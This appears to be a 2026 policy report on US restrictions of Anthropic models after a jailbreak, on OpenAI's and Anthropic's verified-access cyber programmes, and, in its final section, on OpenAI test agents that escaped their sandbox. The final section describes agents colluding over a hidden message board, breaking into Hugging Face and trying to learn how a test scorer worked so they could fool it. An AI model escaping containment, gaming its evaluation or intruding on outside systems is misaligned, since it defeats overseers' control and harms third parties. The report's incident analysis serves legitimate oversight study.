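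The administration described the episode differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said officials had told Anthropic of the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks called the export order a reluctant step and said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official, who told Politico that the government had acted "after begging them for hours to work with us". This conflicts with the Anthropic source's account, in which the company was given a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

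An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share those discussions. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) could not establish whether the government had asked for the tests, though an unnamed source told Politico that the government had wanted Amazon's feedback on the model. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's leading models. If so, an order against only one developer was a strange response to his concern.

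Anthropic tested what the jailbreak had produced, whereas officials seem to have worried about what else it might unlock and whether the company would take a warning seriously. Anthropic's tests can't settle either question. But a jailbreak that unlocks routine work is weak evidence that the same method would unlock the most dangerous abilities, and officials offered no public technical evidence that it did. The favourable verdict of the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Anthropic reported it, also covered the safeguards in place at the time. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which could change this assessment, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

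Anthropic has the better evidence on the severity of the finding, but its handling of the warning is harder to defend. According to an article in Lawfare, the company brushed the concern aside when officials raised it. An administration source told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic could have sent every security request to Opus 4.8 for a few days while its engineers studied the report, and most customers would hardly have noticed.

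Amazon's report also reached officials who already distrusted Anthropic. The administration had fallen out with the company over limits on military use of its models, and had labelled it a supply chain risk. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post account of a dispute about Glasswing. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. So the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it. That would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose partners were supposed to have the abilities that the jailbreak allegedly exposed.

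### What Anthropic promised

Officials reportedly wanted at first safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. They settled for promises about future models and an extra classifier that blocked Amazon's method. Lutnick said on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

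Anthropic published the promises the same day. Before releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, it will give chosen government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test them. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response. It will also show officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. Anthropic promised dedicated teams and computing power for joint research, and said it would work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard.

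It also set up a team to monitor the main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports, and a public programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. These should help with the problem in June, when a serious-sounding report reached the Treasury before anyone had agreed on what it meant.

The published text contains no deadlines or penalties and doesn't give the government a veto, but the example of 12 June gives it one in practice. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Without waiting for an order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. OpenAI described this as a short-term step at the government's request. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a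 de-facto licensing regime". If that is right, the regime has no written criteria, so a developer can't know in advance what approval would require.

### Disarmed defenders and the power to block a release

In their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* of 14 June, Stamos and other security leaders asked the government to lift the order. Nearly 150 people had signed it within two days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Support was not limited to Anthropic's friends, since the signatories included the chief executive of VulnCheck, the firm that later called Glasswing's repair record a staggering failure.

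The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders while attackers kept theirs. They wrote that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that Chinese models anyone could download were only months behind. Because a model has to recognise insecure code to write secure code, they did not think the government should treat that ability as offensive.

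This argument is in some tension with itself, because if other models were nearly as good, defenders could use those for 18 days without much loss. Opus 4.8 stayed available, and according to the letter itself, Fable 5 had blocked so much security work that people in the field joked about it. Mythos 5 is the better example of a real loss, since its users had the full abilities, and Mythos Preview had been well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. But only a few partners had Mythos 5, and some got it back after two weeks.

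The longer-term worry is more convincing. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". A developer that fears a sudden recall can protect itself by making its model refuse anything that resembles finding flaws. Moussouris predicted that no fix could satisfy the government without making Fable 5 less useful to defenders. The order was meant to keep an ability from foreigners, but the added classifier's extra false alarms also made the model slightly worse for American programmers, which supports this prediction.

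There are still reasons for the government to have the power to block a release. A developer that has just launched a product has a strong incentive to judge every jailbreak minor, and if it is wrong, most of the damage falls on people who never chose to use the model. A dangerous jailbreak can also spread within hours, too fast for ordinary rule-making. Days before the order, Amodei argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside testing found unacceptable risks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that he wanted such testing to be mandatory, for cyberattacks among other dangers. He also asked for protection against political favouritism. In its statement while switching Fable 5 off, Anthropic repeated its support for a blocking power but asked for a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

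The signatories disagreed about whether the government should regulate AI at all. If it did, they wanted scientific evaluations, rules made through a democratic process, time for companies to fix problems, and no more restriction than public safety required. The June order seems to have met none of these conditions. Officials published no evaluation or rule, gave Anthropic 90 minutes by Anthropic's account, and shut down a general-purpose product over one category of use.

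Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models and of remedies in proportion to the problem. Fable 5 could already divert security requests to the older model, so the government could have required Anthropic to divert all of them until both sides had examined Amazon's report. This would have applied to foreigners and Americans alike, with no need to check anyone's nationality, and left the rest of the product running. An emergency power of that kind could expire after, say, two weeks unless the government published its reasons. That seems a better use of a blocking power than a worldwide ban with no end date.

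### Allies who depend on access

British, French and Korean customers lost access to Fable 5 on the same evening as Americans, under an order their governments had no say in. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, described the order as a wake-up call.

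Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey made the fullest case for this concern in August 2026. They argue that access to the strongest models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June order showed countries can lose this access within days, regardless of alliances. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI, so nearly every other country has to rent it. Meanwhile, attackers can still use stolen accounts or downloadable models. A country could therefore lose its best defensive tools while facing attacks that use models almost as strong.

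Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded civilian GPS signals until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski expect the same with AI, but most countries can't afford an AI equivalent of Galileo. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

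The June blackout itself is weaker evidence for them than it looks. It hit Americans just as hard, and Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or banks can have depended on it. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from one case, and that basic security failings still explain most successful break-ins.

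The restoration of access supports their case better. The government began by restoring Mythos 5 to US organisations, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating for its international partners. The South Korean episode also supports their case. A source close to Anthropic told Fortune that, weeks before the order, the government had asked the company to cut off a global telecommunications firm, and that Anthropic had quickly done so. News reports identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied having links to China. An ally's company apparently lost its access after a private request, without any public order.

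For countries in this position, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations running critical services use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. These organisations should store the weights themselves, have enough domestic computing power to run them, and regularly practise switching over. They estimate that this national computing capacity would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, compared with billions for training a leading model. Smaller states could share the cost.

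This is sensible advice for everyday work such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, but each layer has a gap. A second American supplier would have helped in June, when OpenAI's models stayed online, but not if the US government had restricted the whole industry. A supplier from another producing country would in practice be Chinese, and many allied governments would refuse to use one in their power grids. The open-weight fallback is weakest at the ability the order targeted. In a joint British and American test in July, the downloadable Kimi K3 gained full control in none of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. Kimi K3's developer also recommends running it on at least 64 specialised processors.

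Woodward and Rogoyski regard diplomacy as the main remaining problem for a well-resourced country like Britain. They want allies to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and some remedy when access fails. But they also say Europe built Galileo because such assurances are never fully credible, and the same doubt applies here. A government that sees an emergency will probably act before consulting its allies, as Washington did in June.

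Their narrower proposal for the producing countries may be more realistic. They suggest that even when a government cuts off the general public, it should preserve access for allied cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and the teams that respond to attacks. Lutnick's annex did something like this for American organisations after two weeks. If the United States and its allies agreed on a similar list in advance, the next order could exempt those defenders from its first day. This would work only if Washington gave up the right to remove names from the list without notice, which Lutnick expressly kept.

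## Verified-access programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and their limits on cloud platforms

For a few days in June, the US government decided which organisations could use Mythos 5. Most defenders who want a less restricted model apply to its developer instead, and prove who they are and what work they do. OpenAI has loosened its safeguards for verified users since February 2026, and Anthropic rebuilt its programme around three tiers in October. Both companies find it easier to give this access to customers they deal with directly than to those who use the models through a cloud platform or a security product.

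### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started with a pilot when GPT-5.3-Codex was its most capable model for cyber work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that the automatic monitors for suspicious activity might hinder honest users. Users restricted by the monitors could regain access to the model by verifying their identity. Businesses could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask for an invitation. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the goal was for very few users to need the programme.

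According to a blog post by the programmer Willison (2026), individuals verified their identity with a photo of a government-issued document, which an outside company, Persona, processed. This ties an account to a real person but does not establish whether that person knows anything about security.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI added higher tiers to its programme. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less security work and could examine compiled programs without their source code. Access required more than an identity check. People already in the programme had to apply again, and OpenAI started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

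GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the access levels using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw. For a verified user, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live site. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the live attack and broke into a test service to show that it worked. OpenAI said this first version was hardly more capable than GPT-5.5 and mainly more permissive. The full version came out on 22 June, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

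Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI reorganised its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and Red. Blue was for most defensive work, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red was for exploit development, penetration testing and advanced research.

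Under Blue, OpenAI switched off the classifiers around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused requests it had been trained to refuse. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3 per cent.

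So for a penetration tester, Blue was hardly better than no approval. OpenAI chose the requests itself, and the test measured only how often the models answered. The Red model was not consistently better at the work. It found more serious unknown flaws than Sol did under Blue, but Sol wrote exploits more efficiently in the standard version of ExploitBench.

OpenAI has since released several stronger models, and approval for Blue has not kept up with them. These were the rules at the end of November, according to OpenAI:

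| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
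| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a further approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets the same treatment from GPT-6.2 Astra as someone who has passed none. OpenAI said in November that it was working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is the most restricted model in the table. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set.

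OpenAI has also tightened its account rules to guard against stolen logins. An individual now needs a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that the user must have with them when signing in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Someone who removes the key can lose approval and have to verify their identity again. For GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation must also send its API requests from network addresses that OpenAI has approved, and an administrator must enable the looser safeguards for particular people or projects.

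### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only its Opus and Sonnet models, while Mythos was available to Glasswing's members. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced tiers that all include Mythos. At higher tiers, the classifiers block fewer requests and applicants have to prove more.

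| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, building detection tools, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, offensive tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks |
| Applicants | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
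| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security duties | Multi-factor sign-in; API keys replaced at least weekly | Sign-in that resists phishing, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection |
| Evidence | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Proof of security work, such as a testing accreditation or certified staff | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
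| US government's part | None described | None described | Reviews every application with Anthropic |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and destroying data on a large scale. Anthropic also warns approved users that the classifiers will sometimes block work that their tier allows.

An in-house red team (employees who attack their own company's systems to test them) needs evidence that the company runs a serious security programme, such as a current security certificate or a bug bounty that has paid researchers for at least a year. The team must also name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. User limits can cause problems for large teams, because every administrator in Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers,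 counts towards the 75-user limit, and exceeding it cuts off the whole organisation until it is back under the limit.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access members will need sign-in that resists phishing and will have to give up long-lived API keys. One-time codes sent by text message won't qualify, because users can be tricked into entering them on a fake login page. In place of long-lived keys, Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which the customer's system proves its identity each time and receives a temporary credential. Claude Console, which currently lets members use keys that expire within a week, will no longer let them use any, as is already the case for the two higher tiers. Banning keys closes off the route that the contractors reportedly used to reach Mythos Preview in April.

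Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if it and the government disagree about an applicant for Specialized Access, the top tier. A British electricity company that wants its own grid attacked as a test would need a review by another country's officials, the kind of dependence Woodward and Rogoyski worried about after the June order. Most operators can avoid this review, since Anthropic says Defense Access suits them. It also says that running a power station doesn't by itself qualify anyone for Specialized Access.

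### Why both companies want records

An identity check happens once, but misuse may begin months later and, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, may be visible only across many requests. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its most permissive models for customers with zero data retention and for those using third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, the purpose of a request and the systems involved.

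Anthropic requires everyone in its verification programme to accept data retention unless it has granted their organisation an exemption. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes this as security specialists accepting more surveillance in exchange for fewer filters.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's approach with the one OpenAI took in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, an automatic system that looks for patterns across a customer's related requests. The text stays on the customer's own servers, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. If the system detects misuse, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity. The customer gets the full alert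 and can decide whether to share more.

This should work well for a bank with one dishonest employee, because the bank can read the alert and investigate. It works less well if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI could suspend the account, but its staff could not read the text to identify the victim, and only the attacker could tell them. False alarms are also harder to sort out when the reviewer sees a category and a severity score instead of the request.

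The approaches have since become more similar. Projects with zero data retention must now set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic is preparing a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the required records in cloud storage they control.

### Taking an approval to another company's cloud

For an approval to work on another company's cloud, Anthropic needs to know which cloud accounts belong to the customers it has approved. According to Anthropic, this works roughly as follows:

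1. The customer opens a free Anthropic account and enters the number of its cloud account.
2. It runs a command in the cloud account, which proves that it controls the account.
3. It applies to the verification programme and waits for a decision.
4. After approval, it switches on its tier for each linked account.

Google's Agent Platform also requires the customer to accept an extra safety agreement and turn on data sharing with Anthropic, separately for each model and each location where it uses the model. On Microsoft Foundry, the customer must set up a Claude model before it can link its subscription. Mythos itself usually takes about five more working days to become available on any of the clouds.

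A linked account identifies the organisation making a request, but the customer decides which employees can use it. Anthropic advises companies with several access tiers to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account, so that a programmer with Defense Access doesn't accidentally get the red team's permissions.

### Why Amazon Bedrock is different

Most customers cannot use an Anthropic approval on Amazon Bedrock, because the platform does not yet support the human review that Anthropic requires.

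Anthropic hasn't explained the difference, but the most likely reason is that it wants its own reviewers to see the text. AWS's staff already review flagged Fable 5 requests on Bedrock, but AWS no longer sends Fable 5 text to Anthropic. AWS's reviewers may not know a customer's tier, which would make it hard to tell whether a working exploit is a warning sign or routine work by a customer with Red Team Access. All three tiers are available on Google's platform, where customers must share data with Anthropic.

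As an exception to this rule, organisations can use the programme on Bedrock if Anthropic has exempted them from data retention. Although these customers have the fewest records, human review is only the default requirement, and Anthropic has presumably found other reasons to trust them. With zero retention, they may use the programme only for their own systems, not for clients.

Everyone else on Bedrock has to wait for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, ask for an exemption, or move the work to Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service that supports every tier. Moving may be simple for a start-up, but it is harder for a bank that spent a year approving Bedrock for sensitive data.

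OpenAI has offered both of its tiers on Bedrock since August. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) says customers must enrol in Daybreak first, but does not explain who reviews suspicious requests on Bedrock. The models available there are older: GPT-5.6 Sol for the Blue tier and GPT-5.6-Cyber for the Red tier. Even so, a customer who can't use Anthropic's Red Team Access on Bedrock may be able to get an exploit-writing model from OpenAI there. In that case, Anthropic loses a customer because of its stricter rule, and exploit-writing ability is still available on Bedrock.

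### Selling the results without selling the model

By default, both companies' approvals cover a customer's own security work. A firm that wants to use a less restricted model for its clients needs more, and what it can get depends on how close the clients come to the model. Anthropic distinguishes these arrangements:

- In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the client finished work that they have reviewed. Firms can apply for this now.
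- In a constrained product, clients use software with the model inside, but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Firms can apply for this at the Defense Access level, with data retention switched on.
- An unconstrained product is anything else that clients use, such as a tool that lets them type instructions to the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

Suppose a security firm sells the web shop a chat tool that runs on Mythos. Anthropic has checked the firm but not the person using the tool, who could be the shop's owner, an employee or someone with a stolen password. If the firm's approval covered all of them, any customer could get access to Mythos by paying the firm, without Anthropic checking them. In a managed service, the same person would have to ask a human tester, who could question a request for an exploit against a competitor's website.

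Anthropic gave a similar reason in August, when it began building Mythos 5 into its partners' products. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs when users can steer the model directly, and a user who can receive only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse it. Anthropic applied this reasoning to its own scanning product, Claude Security, in which Mythos 5 searches the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask it for anything else.

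The constraint reduces the risk but does not remove it. A list of flaws is useful to anyone who holds the code, including someone who stole it. Customers also supply the code that the model reads, and could hide instructions in it that work much like a prompt, even if the product has no text box. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task. Managed services have further protection because a person reads the result before the client does, which may be why Anthropic limits constrained products, but not managed services, to Defense Access.

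OpenAI similarly prohibits ordinary Daybreak customers from reselling their access, building it into products or extending it to outside users. Vendors that want to do so can apply to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that the program started in June by letting vendors put GPT-5.5 with trusted access into products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists large partners such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, along with the testing specialists NCC Group and SpecterOps. Partners do not pass their access to the model on to clients.

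### One firm, two developers and two clouds

Calder Security is a fictional firm with twelve testers. It has been in business for three years and has no formal accreditation, though several testers hold professional certificates. Its clients include the web shop, which wants all work on its systems to stay on AWS, and a group of clinics that insists on Google Cloud. Calder plans to use OpenAI's models through Bedrock for the shop and Claude through Google's Agent Platform for the clinics.

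| Question | OpenAI, through Bedrock | Anthropic, through Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Is Calder a real company? | Review of the organisation | Business registration and identity checks |
| Does it do this kind of work? | Description of its abilities and planned uses | Public details of its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report or client reference |
| Are its accounts secure? | Sign-in that resists phishing | The same, plus company devices and background checks |
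| May it serve clients? | Cyber Partner Program | Approval for each service, with a company officer's sign-off |
| Is this its cloud account? | Daybreak enrolment, then access through Bedrock | Linked project, safety agreement, data sharing |
| Did this client agree to this test? | Left to Calder | Left to Calder |

Calder has to prove most things twice, with slightly different documents. It needs Red Team Access before it can apply for the managed service. If Anthropic meets its targets, Red Team Access takes two weeks and the managed service about another week, but Anthropic admits that demand has made Red Team reviews take longer. This is a nuisance for a twelve-person firm, though probably no worse than the questionnaires that large clients send their suppliers.

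The repeated checks establish who Calder is. Neither developer checks the answer to the question in the last row for each job, although that answer determines whether the work is a penetration test or a crime. Anthropic asks how a managed service works and what clients receive, but does not list the clients' names among its requirements.

Suppose one of Calder's testers wants to break into the computer systems of a jeweller that has never hired the firm. The tester uses the shop's AWS account to ask OpenAI's model to look for flaws in the software the jeweller uses. The tester then uses the clinics' Google project to ask Claude to turn the best one into an exploit.

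OpenAI might notice a pattern, but it would see an approved firm looking for flaws. It has also said that it may have less insight into customers on other companies' platforms. AWS knows that the request came from Calder's account, and its automatic abuse detection might flag the text. Anthropic receives the text of the request through data sharing, and a human reviewer could read it. The reviewer would see an exploit being written by a firm that has permission to write them. If the tester names the jeweller, the reviewer might become suspicious, but would still have to ask Calder whether the jeweller is a client.

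Only Calder can combine the two halves of the evidence and compare them with its contracts. It could do this fairly easily by requiring a job number for every request and checking that each target belongs to the client for that job. The developers' programmes therefore work best against a dishonest employee at an honest firm. If Calder's owner is the attacker, each developer has half the evidence and neither has the client list. If Anthropic expelled Calder, the firm would not automatically lose access to OpenAI's models, since the two companies choose their members separately.

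### Who decides which defenders get in

The security industry noticed early that access had become a competitive advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. It pointed out that restricting the models also lets the two developers make money from them. A vendor may lose customers to a rival with a better model, however good its own staff are.

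OpenAI had tried to answer this complaint in April, when Glasswing had only about forty members besides its launch partners. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI promised to use clear, objective criteria and gradually automate more of the decisions.

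Some of OpenAI's criteria are objective, such as whether an applicant has a valid passport and a security key, and OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees approval. But it also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem", which is subjective and probably favours firms that OpenAI already knows. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so applicants can't learn much from the result. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

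Anthropic publishes more detail than OpenAI about its requirements and describes a route for small firms like Calder. This makes its decisions easier to predict and criticise, although meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Neither company offers an external appeal.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted many more defenders since the spring, and Anthropic has become more open than OpenAI in one respect. Its Defense Access tier gives individuals a Mythos model with fewer blocks, whereas OpenAI's Blue tier keeps the standard safeguards on its strongest models. It is too early to conclude much from this difference, because nobody has tested how much work each tier allows. Approval can change very little, as OpenAI's 2.0 per cent figure shows.

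Independent researchers who write exploits have the strongest grounds for complaint. Neither company accepts applications from individuals for its offensive tier, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. At Anthropic, a lone researcher could get around this by registering a company and earning credit for a published vulnerability in its name, but that seems an odd thing to ask of someone who already has ten years of credits in their own name.

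For most other defenders, money and staff are probably bigger obstacles than verification. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Credits pay for finding more flaws, but a water utility also needs people to fix them. Anthropic acknowledged in October, in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026), that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It promised critical infrastructure operators on-site engineers as well as models, which may help them more than a higher access tier would.

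Dependence on two private companies is still a problem, as a mistake at OpenAI showed this autumn. The company found a flaw in its identity checks and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It apologised and invited the account owners to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. A researcher could have lost an important tool in the middle of an investigation, through no fault of their own, with only OpenAI to complain to.

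OpenAI did not say how many accounts it had removed. Its best-known figures, thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, come from the April announcement and describe planned expansion, not approvals. Anthropic's programme guide gives target times for decisions but not the share of applicants who succeed. To judge whether the criteria are as objective as promised, outsiders would need approvals and refusals broken down by tier, country and size of organisation, with the reasons for each refusal. These figures would show, for instance, whether firms like Calder are approved as often as firms like Accenture.

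## When models under test broke into other companies' systems

Verified-access programmes control which customers may use a model's cyber abilities. Developers' staff also run these models, often before release and with the safeguards reduced. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude had also broken into outside companies.

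### Why developers test with safeguards reduced

Before deciding how to restrict a model, a developer needs to know what it can do without safeguards, because an attacker who jailbreaks it gets those abilities. With its normal safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests, so testing it that way would mostly have measured the safeguards. OpenAI therefore runs its hacking tests on models set to refuse less, without the classifiers that protect its public products. Anthropic also leaves the classifiers off, although the models in the cases below had kept their safety training.

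Most limits on customers don't apply when a developer tests its own model. Checking the user's identity doesn't help when the user is the developer, and a decision not to release a model doesn't stop staff from testing it. OpenAI never meant to sell the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The main protections left are the sandbox, an isolated computer where a model can run programs without affecting anything outside, and any monitoring of what the model does there.

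### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent, a copy of a model that works by itself with software tools, has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code, known as a flag, as proof. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of those 198 were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its public products allow.

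The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software packages through Artifactory, an OpenAI-hosted service that could fetch packages from the internet. Many agents shared the service. They were supposed to work alone, but they found that they could leave each other messages there. They also found flaws in the service that gave them a way onto the internet.

OpenAI had several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report published the same day, 26 August, describe them:

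- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access that it was not supposed to have.
- On 26 May, agents in an unrelated test used login tokens that they had found online to create pages on Hugging Face.
- On 27 June, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
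- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. Staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, rebuilt it, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not realise that the board existed or how much it mattered. By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new board and a new way out, this time through a flaw that Artifactory's maker did not know about.

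*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board up to 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the prototype.

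On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them. The next day, agents exploited unknown flaws in the way Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets to run their own commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level control of several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the site's data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials for other systems, including the company's internal messaging.

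Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Most of its roughly 17,600 actions failed, but private data still left the company. The agents also broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, another cloud service, and used exposed logins for accounts elsewhere.

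### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) first reported, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to get test solutions and cheat. METR gives a different explanation. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

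OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a lot. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

METR had unusually good evidence for this. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, although they relied heavily on AI to analyse them. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone, though a company has little reason to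 invent such embarrassing details.

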